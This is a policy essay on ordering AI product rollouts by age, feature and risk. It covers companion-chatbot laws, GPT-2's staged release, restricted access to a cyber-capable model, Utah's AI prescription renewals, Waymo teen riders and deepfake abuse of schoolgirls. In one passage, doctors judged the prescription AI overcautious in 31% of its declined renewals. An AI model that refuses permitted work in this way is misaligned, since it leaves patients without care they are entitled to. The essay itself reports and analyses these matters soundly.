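Suppose a company sells a homework chatbot that remembers past sessions, speaks aloud and appears as a cartoon owl. The assessment below draws on the British regulator's account of what children can usually manage at each age, and on the two American laws. Its choices are judgements, because nobody has tested this product on children.

| Feature | Age 8 | Age 13 | Age 16 |
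|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of schoolwork | Off until a parent turns it on; keeps topics and errors, not conversations | Off until a parent turns it on; the pupil can see and delete the record | Off until the pupil turns it on |
| Memory of personal matters | Off | Off | Off |
| Voice | Available from the start; the company deletes recordings at once | Off until the pupil chooses it | Off until the pupil chooses it |
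| The owl | A picture and a name, with no feelings or friendship | The same, and no claim to understand the pupil specially | A choice of styles, but no romance or emotional reliance |

Memory can be split into two features. A record that a pupil confuses area with perimeter helps with the next lesson, whereas a record that her parents are fighting lets the owl act like a confidant. New York's rule roughly separates the two by restricting old information about health and personal matters. California's rule is broader and probably covers the record of errors as well. British law lets thirteen-year-olds consent to the use of their data, so the thirteen-year-old in the table needs a parent's consent only because of California law.

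The Information Commissioner's Office notes that literacy varies greatly between the ages of 6 and 9, so speech may help an eight-year-old more than a teenager who reads well. A rule that gave every new feature to older children first would therefore withhold speech from the pupils who most need it. But an eight-year-old may also be quicker to believe that a talking owl is alive. The sensible condition is to keep the voice but not present the character as a living thing.

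The owl becomes riskier in a different way at 13. Young teenagers are exploring relationships, often overestimate how well they can cope online, and may avoid telling their parents about problems. For these reasons, an owl that listens without judging could appeal to them. By 16 many can protect themselves better, though the regulator warns that their technical skills may be ahead of their emotional ones.

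New York's list causes trouble for even a modest version. If the owl calls itself a pupil's tutor, it may be claiming a professional relationship. "Brilliant work!" could count as flattery, and asking a frustrated child whether she would like a break could count as raising her emotions unprompted. The law exempts chatbots that only provide research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on any other topic. Read literally, this means an exempt chatbot could not respond to a child who says she wants to hurt herself.

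California's time limits also fit homework badly if the owl counts as a companion. Eichen and Leong explain that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it may cover a product sold for another purpose. A sixteen-year-old revising for exams would then have to stop after two hours unless a parent raised the limit. Both states make exceptions at 16, but they draw their main line at 18 and treat an eight-year-old much like a sixteen-year-old. The five British age bands fit the term "age-appropriate" better.

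### Design codes and free speech

An American design code has to satisfy the First Amendment. In 2022 California passed an Age-Appropriate Design Code Act modelled on Britain's design code, and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued. A federal judge blocked the act in September 2023.

In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the part of that order covering impact assessments, reasoning that the state could not make companies judge which material might harm children and then use them as censors. It sent the rest back for closer analysis of each provision. In March 2025 the judge blocked the whole act again, largely because its coverage depended on the content of a service, and California appealed. The ruling against impact assessments weakened more than one clause of the act, because they do more than any other part of the British model to make companies look for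 harm.

Rules about features have done better in court. In September 2025 the same appeals court let California enforce most of a separate law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, though it blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes on posts. By that reasoning, SB 1119's rules on session length and notifications look fairly safe. New York's bans on opinions and flattery are more vulnerable to legal challenge, because an official can enforce them only by judging what the chatbot said.

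Supporters can reply that a chatbot's output is the company's own product, unlike a post that a stranger wrote. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects that output. In a case about the death of a young Character.AI user, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech at that early stage. SB 1119 may also fare better in court than the 2022 act because its risk assessment covers injuries from using the chatbot, such as severe psychological harm, rather than a general category of harmful content, though a challenger would probably still compare the two.

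### Rules written before the harms are known

Design standards require legislators to guess which features are dangerous. New York chose twelve hours and California chose one, and neither text gives a reason for preferring these to six hours or ninety minutes. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, calls New York's categories "broadly worded and somewhat undefined". She thinks it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

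A design rule based on a wrong guess can also do harm. An unprompted question about a child's mood might deepen the child's dependence on the AI, or it might lead the child to admit for the first time to being bullied. New York bans such questions without evidence on which happens more often.

The laws can adapt to some extent. New York's attorney general can extend the law to more features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, but the text doesn't authorize removing a category that turns out to be useful. California requires companies to repeat the risk assessment after substantial changes and lets outsiders report incidents to the companies. The state will also collect complaints directly from 2028. These complaints, like the reports that count under the EU AI Act, will reveal little about slow harms.

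A design condition can replace waiting when testers can provoke the harm before launch, because a standard can then exclude it and children lose nothing by joining at once. But if the harm takes years to appear, a product can meet every standard and still injure children. It is better to keep features such as long-term emotional memory off, as California does by default for younger users, while researchers study them in small groups.

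### Compliance without evidence about children

A company can follow every procedure and still learn very little about the children who use its product. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Children’s code research* reports that nearly half of the businesses it surveyed felt they fully conformed to the British code, but this is their own opinion. Some companies had not even done the paperwork. Mondaq's *ICO continues to show teeth when it comes to protecting children's data* describes a fine for a company that let teenagers use its service but had not assessed the risks to children before January 2025.

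SB 1119 also requires independent audits every two years, which should catch a company that ignores its own policies. But auditors mainly check whether those policies exist, whether the company follows them, and how it tested its safeguards. For chatbots released before 2029, the first audit is not due until January 2029, a year and a half after the main duties begin. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares small firms a heavy cost, but it also covers many makers of companion apps, which may be the riskiest products.

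A company can base the required risk assessment entirely on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) if it explains why it ran no other tests. Since the safety of an answer depends on who receives it, a benchmark may miss the danger to a particular child. The law requires testing with children and parents from 2028, but only to see whether they can find and use the safety controls.

Legislators could close this gap by making some features conditional on trial results. A company that wanted to offer long-term memory to thirteen-year-olds might first have to run a trial like those suggested for toys, measuring sleep, time with friends and how hard users found it to stop, and publish the results even if they were bad. Testing older teenagers first would again make younger children wait, but only for the features in doubt.

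## The case for early release in steps, with correction in use

A trial can only measure the harms its designers thought to look for. Many AI developers argue that ordinary use reveals more, because people do things with a product that no tester imagined. They favor releasing a product early, to a few people or in a weak version, then fixing the faults that appear and widening access. Gans's model gives this view some support, because in it people can learn about a technology only after someone has adopted it.

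### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was an early language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, fearing that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI did not call this a "staged release" until May, according to MIT Technology Review. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI used findings from the smaller versions to decide about releasing the larger ones. They also hoped the delay would give researchers and the public time to prepare.

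The sizes below count parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Step in 2019 | Size | What OpenAI wanted to learn, or had learned |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Whether anyone would misuse a weak version; staff watched online forums |
| May | 355 million | Whether outsiders could detect machine-written text and study its biases, using sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | In one group, 72% of people found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
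| November | 1.5 billion | Readers rated the largest version's credibility at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version |

Some of the findings could have justified a longer delay. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but the detector it published in November caught only about 95% of the largest model's output. OpenAI released that model anyway because it was barely more convincing than the previous one and staff had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company had said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plans, but it had not said which findings would do so. Without a threshold set in advance, it could treat mixed results as grounds for release.

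Waiting was also becoming less useful. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI completed its staged release partly to give the field a full example of one.

None of these steps was reversible, because OpenAI published the weights each time. A developer can withdraw a model only while its weights stay private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. Serious research on social effects can take weeks to years.

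### From staged release to iterative deployment

OpenAI now calls its approach iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, the company says it used to expect a sudden leap to human-level AI, but now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next safer. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI attributes its caution over GPT-2 to the older view. It accepts that some future risks may be unacceptable, and says it might then limit a system to trusted users or controlled settings.

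Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 report and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history, saying that GPT-2's release had itself been iterative. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the statement biased OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard is especially bad for people exposed to slow harms, because evidence of those harms appears late.

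In 2019 each step was a larger version of the same model. Under iterative deployment, a step is often a new model or product that can reach everyone at once, as ChatGPT did in November 2022. People get weaker systems before stronger ones, but vulnerable users, such as a lonely fifteen-year-old, may get each new system on the same day as everyone else.

OpenAI's strongest recent example of correction in use was much more limited. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access and added tests and safeguards before restoring limited use. This is good evidence for small, closely monitored steps, but weaker evidence for early public release, because OpenAI found the failures before the public had the model.

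### Who got Anthropic's Mythos models first

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. These groups could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

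On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the original partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

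Anthropic had said that before any wider release it must develop safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards yet. One week later it declared its safeguards robust enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 passes most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Selected partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these restrictions lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that a public version came less than three months after the restricted model.

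Outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards before the launch, so the decision had evidence behind it. But Anthropic both wrote the condition and judged that the condition had been met. The US government then suspended access to both models through an export control directive, and Anthropic later restored access. An outside body could therefore stop the release, but it didn't use the company's condition to do so. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the two tiers were still in place in September, with Fable 5.1 generally available and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners.

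This order is based on the risk of misuse. Security experts came first because they could do the most good with the model and the least harm. Their age, health or tendency to become attached to a chatbot played no part in the choice. A safeguard that diverts questions about hacking also does not protect someone who stays up all night talking to the model.

In one sense, Project Glasswing gave the most vulnerable access first, since a water company that attackers might target needs the model to defend itself. But access to a companion chatbot exposes a person to harm, so the project's success is little help in deciding when children should get one.

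### How developers treat minors

Developers deal with age separately, through minimum ages and restrictions on particular features. They change these policies often, and most of those described below date from 2025 and early 2026.

| Company | Minimum age for its main chatbot | Features limited or delayed for minors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | Parents with linked accounts can turn off memory, voice and image generation, and agent mode in OpenAI's browser |
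| Google | 13 in most countries; younger children can join through an account a parent manages | Google reserves some agents, which act on a user's behalf, for adults |
| Meta | 13 | Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 but kept its general assistant open to them |
| Anthropic | 18 | Other companies may build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards |

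Google has come closest to giving adults access first. It opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to adults in March 2023 and to teenagers that November, then began admitting under-13s with parental supervision in 2025. Eight months of adult use can expose offensive answers or weak filters, but not harms that develop slowly.

Meta and OpenAI made some of their main changes after public scandals. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued it. Meta's suspension followed a Reuters report that its internal guidelines had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Both companies corrected their products in use, but only after teenagers had been using them.

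Anthropic's age limit is the strictest, though it relies largely on users to state their age truthfully. Anthropic also lets other companies offer its models to children, so a child who is too young to use Claude itself can use a Claude model in, say, a tutoring app.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Rollouts outside the AI laboratories involve more regulators. In Utah, Doctronic runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 common drugs, including birth control and some psychiatric medicines. It excludes controlled substances, pain medicines, ADHD drugs, injectables and anything that requires regular laboratory tests (Medical Economics, 2026). The system cannot start or change a treatment. The rollout therefore starts with the less dangerous drugs, much as the proposals for hospitals start with low-risk tasks.

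Doctronic is supposed to reduce physician review in three phases. In the first, a doctor must approve every renewal. Fortune (2026) reports that this lasts for the first 250 renewals in each drug category, after which doctors check a random 10%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a different schedule, in which doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

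A review of 250 renewals can easily miss rare mistakes. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Checking 10% of later renewals would catch an isolated error only one time in ten, though an error repeated in ten renewals would have about a 65% chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

The pilot has moved cautiously. It was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When second opinions are included for cases where the first doctor wanted more information, at least one doctor approved 97%. Doctronic had earlier advertised 99.2% agreement with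 clinicians. The measures may differ, but the gap illustrates why the state was right to collect its own evidence.

When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it overcautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. Correction in use can therefore loosen a safeguard as well as tighten it, and a retuned system may make mistakes that could not have shown up in the earlier reviews. The count of reviewed renewals should arguably restart after each such change.

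The figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, but the state has ordered an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents after about three months and says the office may require changes if it observes risks. It gives no error rate that would end the pilot. In April the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it went live, called for its immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot running and set up a working group with the board. A presentation by the State of Utah says the pilot has since removed one drug from its list and tightened its requirements for continuity of care. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it will not step in.

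Meanwhile the wider programme has added a second company, Legion Health, which may renew some psychiatric medicines, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's system must pass a patient to a human clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Few other rules in these rollouts depend on a person's vulnerability. By October the programme included four companies, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, had warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that officials approve one narrow use and soon find they have admitted far more AI than they intended.

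### Driverless taxis and teenagers

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 but did not let teenagers there ride alone until July 2025. Waymo (2025) argued that teenagers would be safer, because car crashes are a leading cause of death at their age. The first teen accounts were for ages 14 to 17. Waymo now also accepts 13-year-olds in eight metropolitan areas if a parent links the accounts. Younger children must ride with an adult.

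Waymo's long experience with adult passengers is useful for its teen service because a car's driving does not depend much on the passenger's age. That experience is less useful for predicting what a 13-year-old will do when the car stops in an unfamiliar place. For those cases, Waymo has a support line that can add a parent to the call, and it can send a replacement car if necessary. The company cites its general driving record in support of the teen service, but it does not seem to have used a public threshold to decide when teenagers could join.

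Claims Journal (2025) reported that California did not allow unaccompanied minors in driverless cars, and Waymo still lists no Californian city for teen accounts. Some parents ignore the rule. In Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult*, a San Francisco mother says her 14-year-old takes a robotaxi about once a week, as do her friends. These children ride without the linked account that Waymo requires of teenagers in Phoenix, so the ban may leave them with fewer protections than supervised access would.

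Regulators have more power over the cars themselves. The California Public Utilities Commission must approve Waymo's passenger safety plan, and did so again in August 2026, when the company expanded its service area and introduced a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes stricter safety criteria for permits and more tools for enforcing them.

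After 13 incidents around construction zones in April and May 2026, Waymo recalled its software and kept nearly 4,000 cars off freeways until it had a fix (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). In November, California banned Waymo from freeways. The company then stopped freeway trips nationwide, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A single state regulator can therefore protect passengers in other states.

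### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea introduced AI textbooks by school grade, starting in March 2025 with the third and fourth years of elementary school and the first years of middle and high school. The textbooks covered mathematics, English and computing, and the software adjusted exercises to each pupil. Other grades were due to follow in 2026 and 2027. The plan left out the two youngest grades, but its first step included both eight-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds.

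The education ministry announced which textbooks had passed its review only about three months before lessons began. It had planned for every school to use them, but after parents and teachers objected, it made them optional for the first year. About a third of schools adopted them, and teachers complained of technical faults and extra work.

In August 2025 the National Assembly downgraded the books from official textbooks to supplementary material, which schools are not required to use. Many schools dropped them. Opposition parties had passed a similar measure in December 2024, before any pupil had used the books in class, but the acting president vetoed it. The final decision therefore resulted at least as much from a change of government as from classroom evidence.

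Expanding grade by grade makes sense if the ministry learns something from each grade before adding the next. Under this plan, grades joined on a fixed schedule. To get evidence, the ministry could have assigned the books to some schools at random, compared their results with the other schools' over a year, and expanded only if pupils with the books learned more.

### Who could say no to the next step

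| Rollout | Stated test for the next step | Rule for stopping | Somebody outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah renewals | A set number of reviewed renewals, but no published pass mark | The state may require changes; it has published no error rate that would end the pilot | The state's AI office decides; the medical board asked for a halt and did not get one |
| Waymo teen accounts | No public threshold | Regulators can restrict or suspend driving permits, but nothing specific to teenagers | California bars teenagers from riding alone; in Phoenix Waymo chose when to admit them |
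| South Korean textbooks | None; the school calendar set the pace | None in advance | The ministry reviewed the books; the National Assembly downgraded them |

Utah comes closest to a proper test, but it counts how many renewals doctors have reviewed and doesn't state how good the results must be. A stricter rule might end full review only once the state was confident that fewer than one renewal in 1,000 was dangerous. That would take about 3,000 reviews if doctors found no dangerous renewals, and more if they found any.

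*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral outside body, a "staged release board", decide who gets early access to a model, so that auditors would not have to fear that the developer would cut them off for unflattering results. The board was mainly meant to expose a wider range of uses, but it could also make sure that some early testers study older or isolated users, whom a company might otherwise overlook.

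### Test subjects who never agreed

The main objection to early release is that it turns users into test subjects without their consent. Volunteers in a drug trial hear about the risks first, but chatbot users have usually only accepted the terms of use. Other people don't get even that choice, such as a driver in the lane next to a robotaxi or a girl whose classmates put her photograph into an image generator.

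Developers reply that no set of tests can anticipate everything a system will do, so the first real users face some risk however long a company waits. They argue that it is safer to find faults while a system is weak and has few users. Anthropic adds that rivals may soon release equally capable models without safeguards, so holding back its own would not protect people for long. If the product works, delay also harms the people it would have protected, as Waymo's argument about teenage road deaths implies.

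Somebody therefore has to go first, but that does not mean they should be unaware of it. Developers already limit early access when they fear misuse. Partners signed agreements to study GPT-2, for example, and organisations had to meet security requirements to join Project Glasswing. Developers could do the same when they fear harm to users, by first giving a companion chatbot only to adults who know they are testing it.

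## The case against ordering by groups of people

Critics of ordering by group argue that adults differ too much from one another for age 18 to be the main dividing line. A company that tests a companion chatbot on consenting adults before admitting children assumes that adults run less risk. That may be true on average, but the volunteers could include a 78-year-old widower who is losing his memory. Sorting users also does little for people hurt by someone else's use of AI.

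### Risk across a lifetime

Williams and Scurrell's Lifespan Vulnerability Matrix lists, for each of six stages of life, which of their five factors they consider elevated and the harms they expect to follow.

| Age | Elevated factors | Main harms they expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Poor grasp of what the system is; still learning basic skills | Treating the AI as a person; obeying a dangerous instruction |
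| 8–12 | The same two, plus a risk that AI replaces human company | Handing over schoolwork too early; seeing ever more content that invites comparison with others |
| 13–17 | Difficulty stopping; still learning skills; AI replacing company | Dependence; a chatbot mishandling a crisis |
| 18–25 | Still learning professional skills; decisions with real consequences | Relying on AI before being able to do the job alone |
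| 26–64 | Decisions with real consequences | Acting on a wrong answer with authority over money or other people |
| 65 and over | Declining grasp of what the system is; difficulty stopping; decisions with real consequences; AI replacing company | Fraud with fake voices and images; loss of human contact |

Working-age adults have only one elevated factor, but it multiplies the damage from every error. An accountant who believes a false answer about tax may file wrong returns for forty clients, whereas a child who believes it loses nothing. Williams and Scurrell cite lawyers who submitted briefs relying on precedents that an AI invented, and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. An adults-first rule gives a new system to the people whose mistakes do the most harm, when its faults are least known. The rule may still be right for a toy or a homework helper, because adults are better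 at recognising that a system is fallible, but it is a poor guide for software that advises doctors or benefits officials.

People over 65 have four of the five factors, but the main harms Williams and Scurrell document for them are fraud using cloned voices and insurers' alleged use of software to deny care. Delaying older people's access to chatbots would have prevented neither harm. Williams and Scurrell say it is an open question whether AI companions add to older people's human contact or replace it.

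The matrix is a proposal that researchers have not yet validated. Williams and Scurrell say its factors and stages serve to structure hypotheses, and that the factors may not be independent of one another. Counting the factors also treats them as equally important. Children under eight have two factors, so the count ranks them as less vulnerable than teenagers, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that vulnerability peaks at both ends of life.

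Williams and Scurrell don't want older people to get access to AI last. They want regulators to replace yes-or-no age limits with a classification of risk by stage of development, and to treat AI aimed at older or impaired people as high-risk by default. Before releasing a product, developers would have to show how much of the matrix of stages and risks outside evaluators had covered. A stage counts as covered for a given risk only if there is a test, a baseline to compare results with, and a threshold for flagging a problem. This would delay the product for everyone until evaluators had tested it for all its likely users, instead of delaying access only for some groups.

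### Layers of vulnerability

The bioethicist Florencia Luna objects to treating vulnerability as a label fixed to a group. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* recounts her example of a woman who is vulnerable because her country limits women's reproductive rights, not simply because she is a woman. If she is also poor and illiterate, she is more vulnerable than a rich, educated woman in the same country. Luna calls each source of risk a layer, which can come from the person, such as age or illness, or from outside, such as a policy. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* uses "trigger" for a condition that turns the risk into harm.

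A fifteen-year-old who has just changed schools, has no friends yet and talks to a chatbot alone at night has three layers of vulnerability: her age, her isolation and her lack of supervision. A cruel message from an old classmate could be the trigger. A forty-year-old who has moved abroad for work may share every layer except age. Some layers can also be removed one at a time. The company could end sessions at midnight, or the school could find the girl a lunch club, and either might help her more than making her wait three years for an account.

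Applying this idea takes judgement. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, a case study of psychiatric inpatients whom researchers left out of genetic studies, favours assessing each study separately and warns ethics committees against box-ticking. A committee can make such judgements for a few hundred research subjects, but a company with fifty million users would have to automate them.

The legal theorist Martha Fineman rejects the category of vulnerable groups. In *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008), she argues that vulnerability is universal and constant. In *Universality, Vulnerability, and Collective Responsibility* (2021), she adds that everyone has a body that can fail and depends throughout life on other people and institutions. She concludes that the law should not set children, the elderly or anyone else apart as "vulnerable populations", a label that often stigmatises them.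 In her view, the state should instead make sure that the institutions everyone relies on work well, while still responding to particular injuries.

Applied to AI, her view suggests building products that are safe for people at their weakest and then releasing them to everyone. But it offers little guidance when a product falls short of that standard. Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis (2025), in *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki*, note that critics often find universal accounts too broad to support special protection. If a company's pilot has only a thousand places, knowing that every applicant is vulnerable doesn't help the company choose whom to admit.

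### When protection becomes exclusion

Lindholm and colleagues trace how the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for medical research on people, has gradually moved away from labelling groups as vulnerable. The 2000 revision gave five examples of vulnerable groups, and the 2013 revision named none. The 2024 revision says that people may find themselves in "a situation of more vulnerability" because of factors that may be permanent, depend on context or change over time. It also warns that exclusion from research can perpetuate or worsen differences in health, so researchers must weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion.

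Excluding children from research left doctors guessing their doses for decades. *Shared decision making in mental health* describes a similar pattern for people with mental illness. The label leads to stigma and overprotection, researchers leave these people out, and the resulting lack of knowledge makes them less safe. If an AI company barred anyone diagnosed with depression, users would also have a reason to hide the diagnosis, and the chatbot would then be less likely to respond to it properly.

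The Declaration of Helsinki covers research, in which participants have safeguards and somebody records the results. An ordinary product launch often has neither, so leaving people out may deny them access without reducing what is learned about how the product affects them. The argument from Helsinki is therefore strongest against leaving people out of pilots and trials. The Declaration also requires only that the harms of exclusion be weighed against the harms of inclusion, and for some products the harms of inclusion will be greater.

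### The Almendralejo case

In the Almendralejo case of 2023, boys made fake nudes of twenty local girls aged 11 to 15. The juvenile court found that the boys had used links on Telegram, a messaging app, to find at least two AI tools. They took photographs from the girls' social media profiles, combined the faces with other naked bodies and shared the results in two WhatsApp groups (Sánchez Benítez, 2025, *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?*). According to press reports, one girl swore to her parents that she had done nothing. A mother told Reuters that many of the girls had suffered in silence because they were afraid of being blamed (Irish Legal News' *Spain*).

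On 20 June 2024 the court held fifteen boys responsible for twenty offences of degrading treatment and twenty of distributing child pornography. It gave them a year's supervised release, with lessons on relationships, technology and equality. Spain's data protection agency later fined one of them €2,000, reduced to €1,200 because he admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily.

The girls had never used the tools, so delaying their own access would not have protected them. Giving older children access first might have made things worse. Spanish juvenile courts try only people who were at least 14 at the time of the offence, so the fifteen boys would have got access before their youngest victims. Even an effective ban on all minors would leave adults with the same tools. In October 2026 a criminal court in Seville convicted three people over AI nudes of former classmates, according to Público's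 *Tres condenados por desnudar a excompañeras de clase con IA* (2026). The three were presumably adults at the time of the offence, because ordinary criminal courts in Spain do not try minors.

Such images are now common. AIthropology Lab's *A profile picture was all it took* (2026) reports a UNICEF estimate based on surveys of about a thousand internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of eleven countries. At least 1.2 million children there had been the subject of sexually explicit manipulated images in the previous year, including one child in 25 in some of the countries. Spain was not among them, but researchers surveyed 2,220 pupils at state secondary schools in the Spanish province of Almería. There, 1.4% of pupils from families of Spanish origin and 3.5% of those from families of Moroccan origin reported manipulated sexual images of themselves. In July 2026 police were investigating a 14-year-old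 in Logroño over another such case (Europa Press' *De Badajoz al último caso en Logroño* (2026)).

For harms like these, deployment has to be ordered by feature or use. Software that undresses real people in photographs has no safe group of first users, so it should not be released to anyone. The objection is weaker for harms such as dependence on an AI companion or the loss of a skill, because they fall mainly on the person using the product, and denying that person access prevents them.

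### Why age is easier to use than distress

Supporters of age limits can accept that age is a crude sign of vulnerability and still favor using it because companies can check it. Age checks make many mistakes near the limit, but a birth certificate can settle a dispute, and a person's age does not change with their circumstances. A company can usually learn about distress, isolation or cognitive decline only by asking users, who may not know or want to say, or by watching them closely.

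The measures that Williams and Scurrell suggest involve monitoring users closely. They include session length, how long a user takes to leave, how often the user returns, and how much the user talks to AI compared with people. A company already has the first three in its records, but to measure the last it would need to know about the user's friends, phone calls and visits. Software that tracked a user's confusion over several years might also detect dementia before the family did, and the company could sell that information or use it to sell things to the user.

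Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem the protection paradox in *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices*. A journalist had asked the lead author to analyse a popular Dutch family's YouTube channel with image-recognition software. The aim was to support stricter rules by measuring how often the children appeared, what emotions they showed and how often they were partly undressed. Gathering that evidence meant scanning the children's faces and bodies again. The team paused before running the analysis. To measure how often the children appeared, it chose to detect only whether any child was in the picture, because tracking each child would have meant building an archive of their faces. Similarly, a chatbot company could suggest a break after four hours without recording a guess that the user is depressed.

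An upper age limit for companion chatbots would be harder to justify than a lower one, and more insulting, even though age can be checked in both cases. Someone excluded at 65 would be excluded for life, whereas a child only has to wait until 18. Many people over 65 also have none of the problems in the matrix.

### Two rules applied to 1,000 users

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who want to use a companion chatbot, 200 are under 18. Without any rule, the chatbot would seriously harm 40 of the minors and 60 of the 800 adults. A minor's risk is 20% and an adult's is 7.5%, yet most of the people harmed are adults.

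An age rule bars minors. Its checks catch 90% of them and wrongly turn away 5% of adults. Under a behaviour rule, the company lets everyone in, monitors their conversations and removes anyone who seems to be heading for harm. The monitoring catches 70% of the people who are heading for harm, and the company wrongly removes 15% of the rest. The last column assumes that the company applies the age rule first and that the monitoring works equally well on everyone admitted.

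| | Age rule | Behaviour rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom the rule stops | 39 | 70 | 82 |
| People at risk whom it misses | 61 | 30 | 18 |
| People it shuts out needlessly | 181 | 135 | 289 |
| People whose conversations the company monitors | 0 | 1,000 | 780 |

On these numbers, the behaviour rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than the age rule. Monitoring would do about as well as the age rule even if it spotted only 39% of the people at risk and wrongly removed 20% of the others.

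However, the behaviour rule can remove people only after they have used the product, so it cannot decide who should go first. If half of the 70 had suffered serious harm before the company noticed, the rule would protect only 35 people, fewer than the age rule. The comparison also depends on who is at risk. If 80 of the 100 were minors, the age rule would stop 73 of them and needlessly shut out 147 people. That is close to the behaviour rule's result, and it requires no monitoring of conversations.

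Both rules look worse because the example's only response is to shut people out. Removing 135 people by mistake does real damage if some of them rely on the chatbot for companionship. If the company instead turned off romantic role-play or suggested calling a friend, a false alarm would harm the user much less, and the company could act on weaker signs.

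## Whether harm to young users can be undone

A company that shuts out a teenager by mistake can let them back in, but some harms from the product itself are permanent. Death is one, though it is often hard to establish what part a chatbot played. For most other harms to young users, researchers have better evidence that the harm occurs than that it lasts.

### Deaths after long conversations with chatbots

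Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders, and Google that October. According to the newspaper Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*.

The judge let most of her claims proceed, but the case never reached trial. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it, along with four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court then dismissed the suit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contain no admission of liability.

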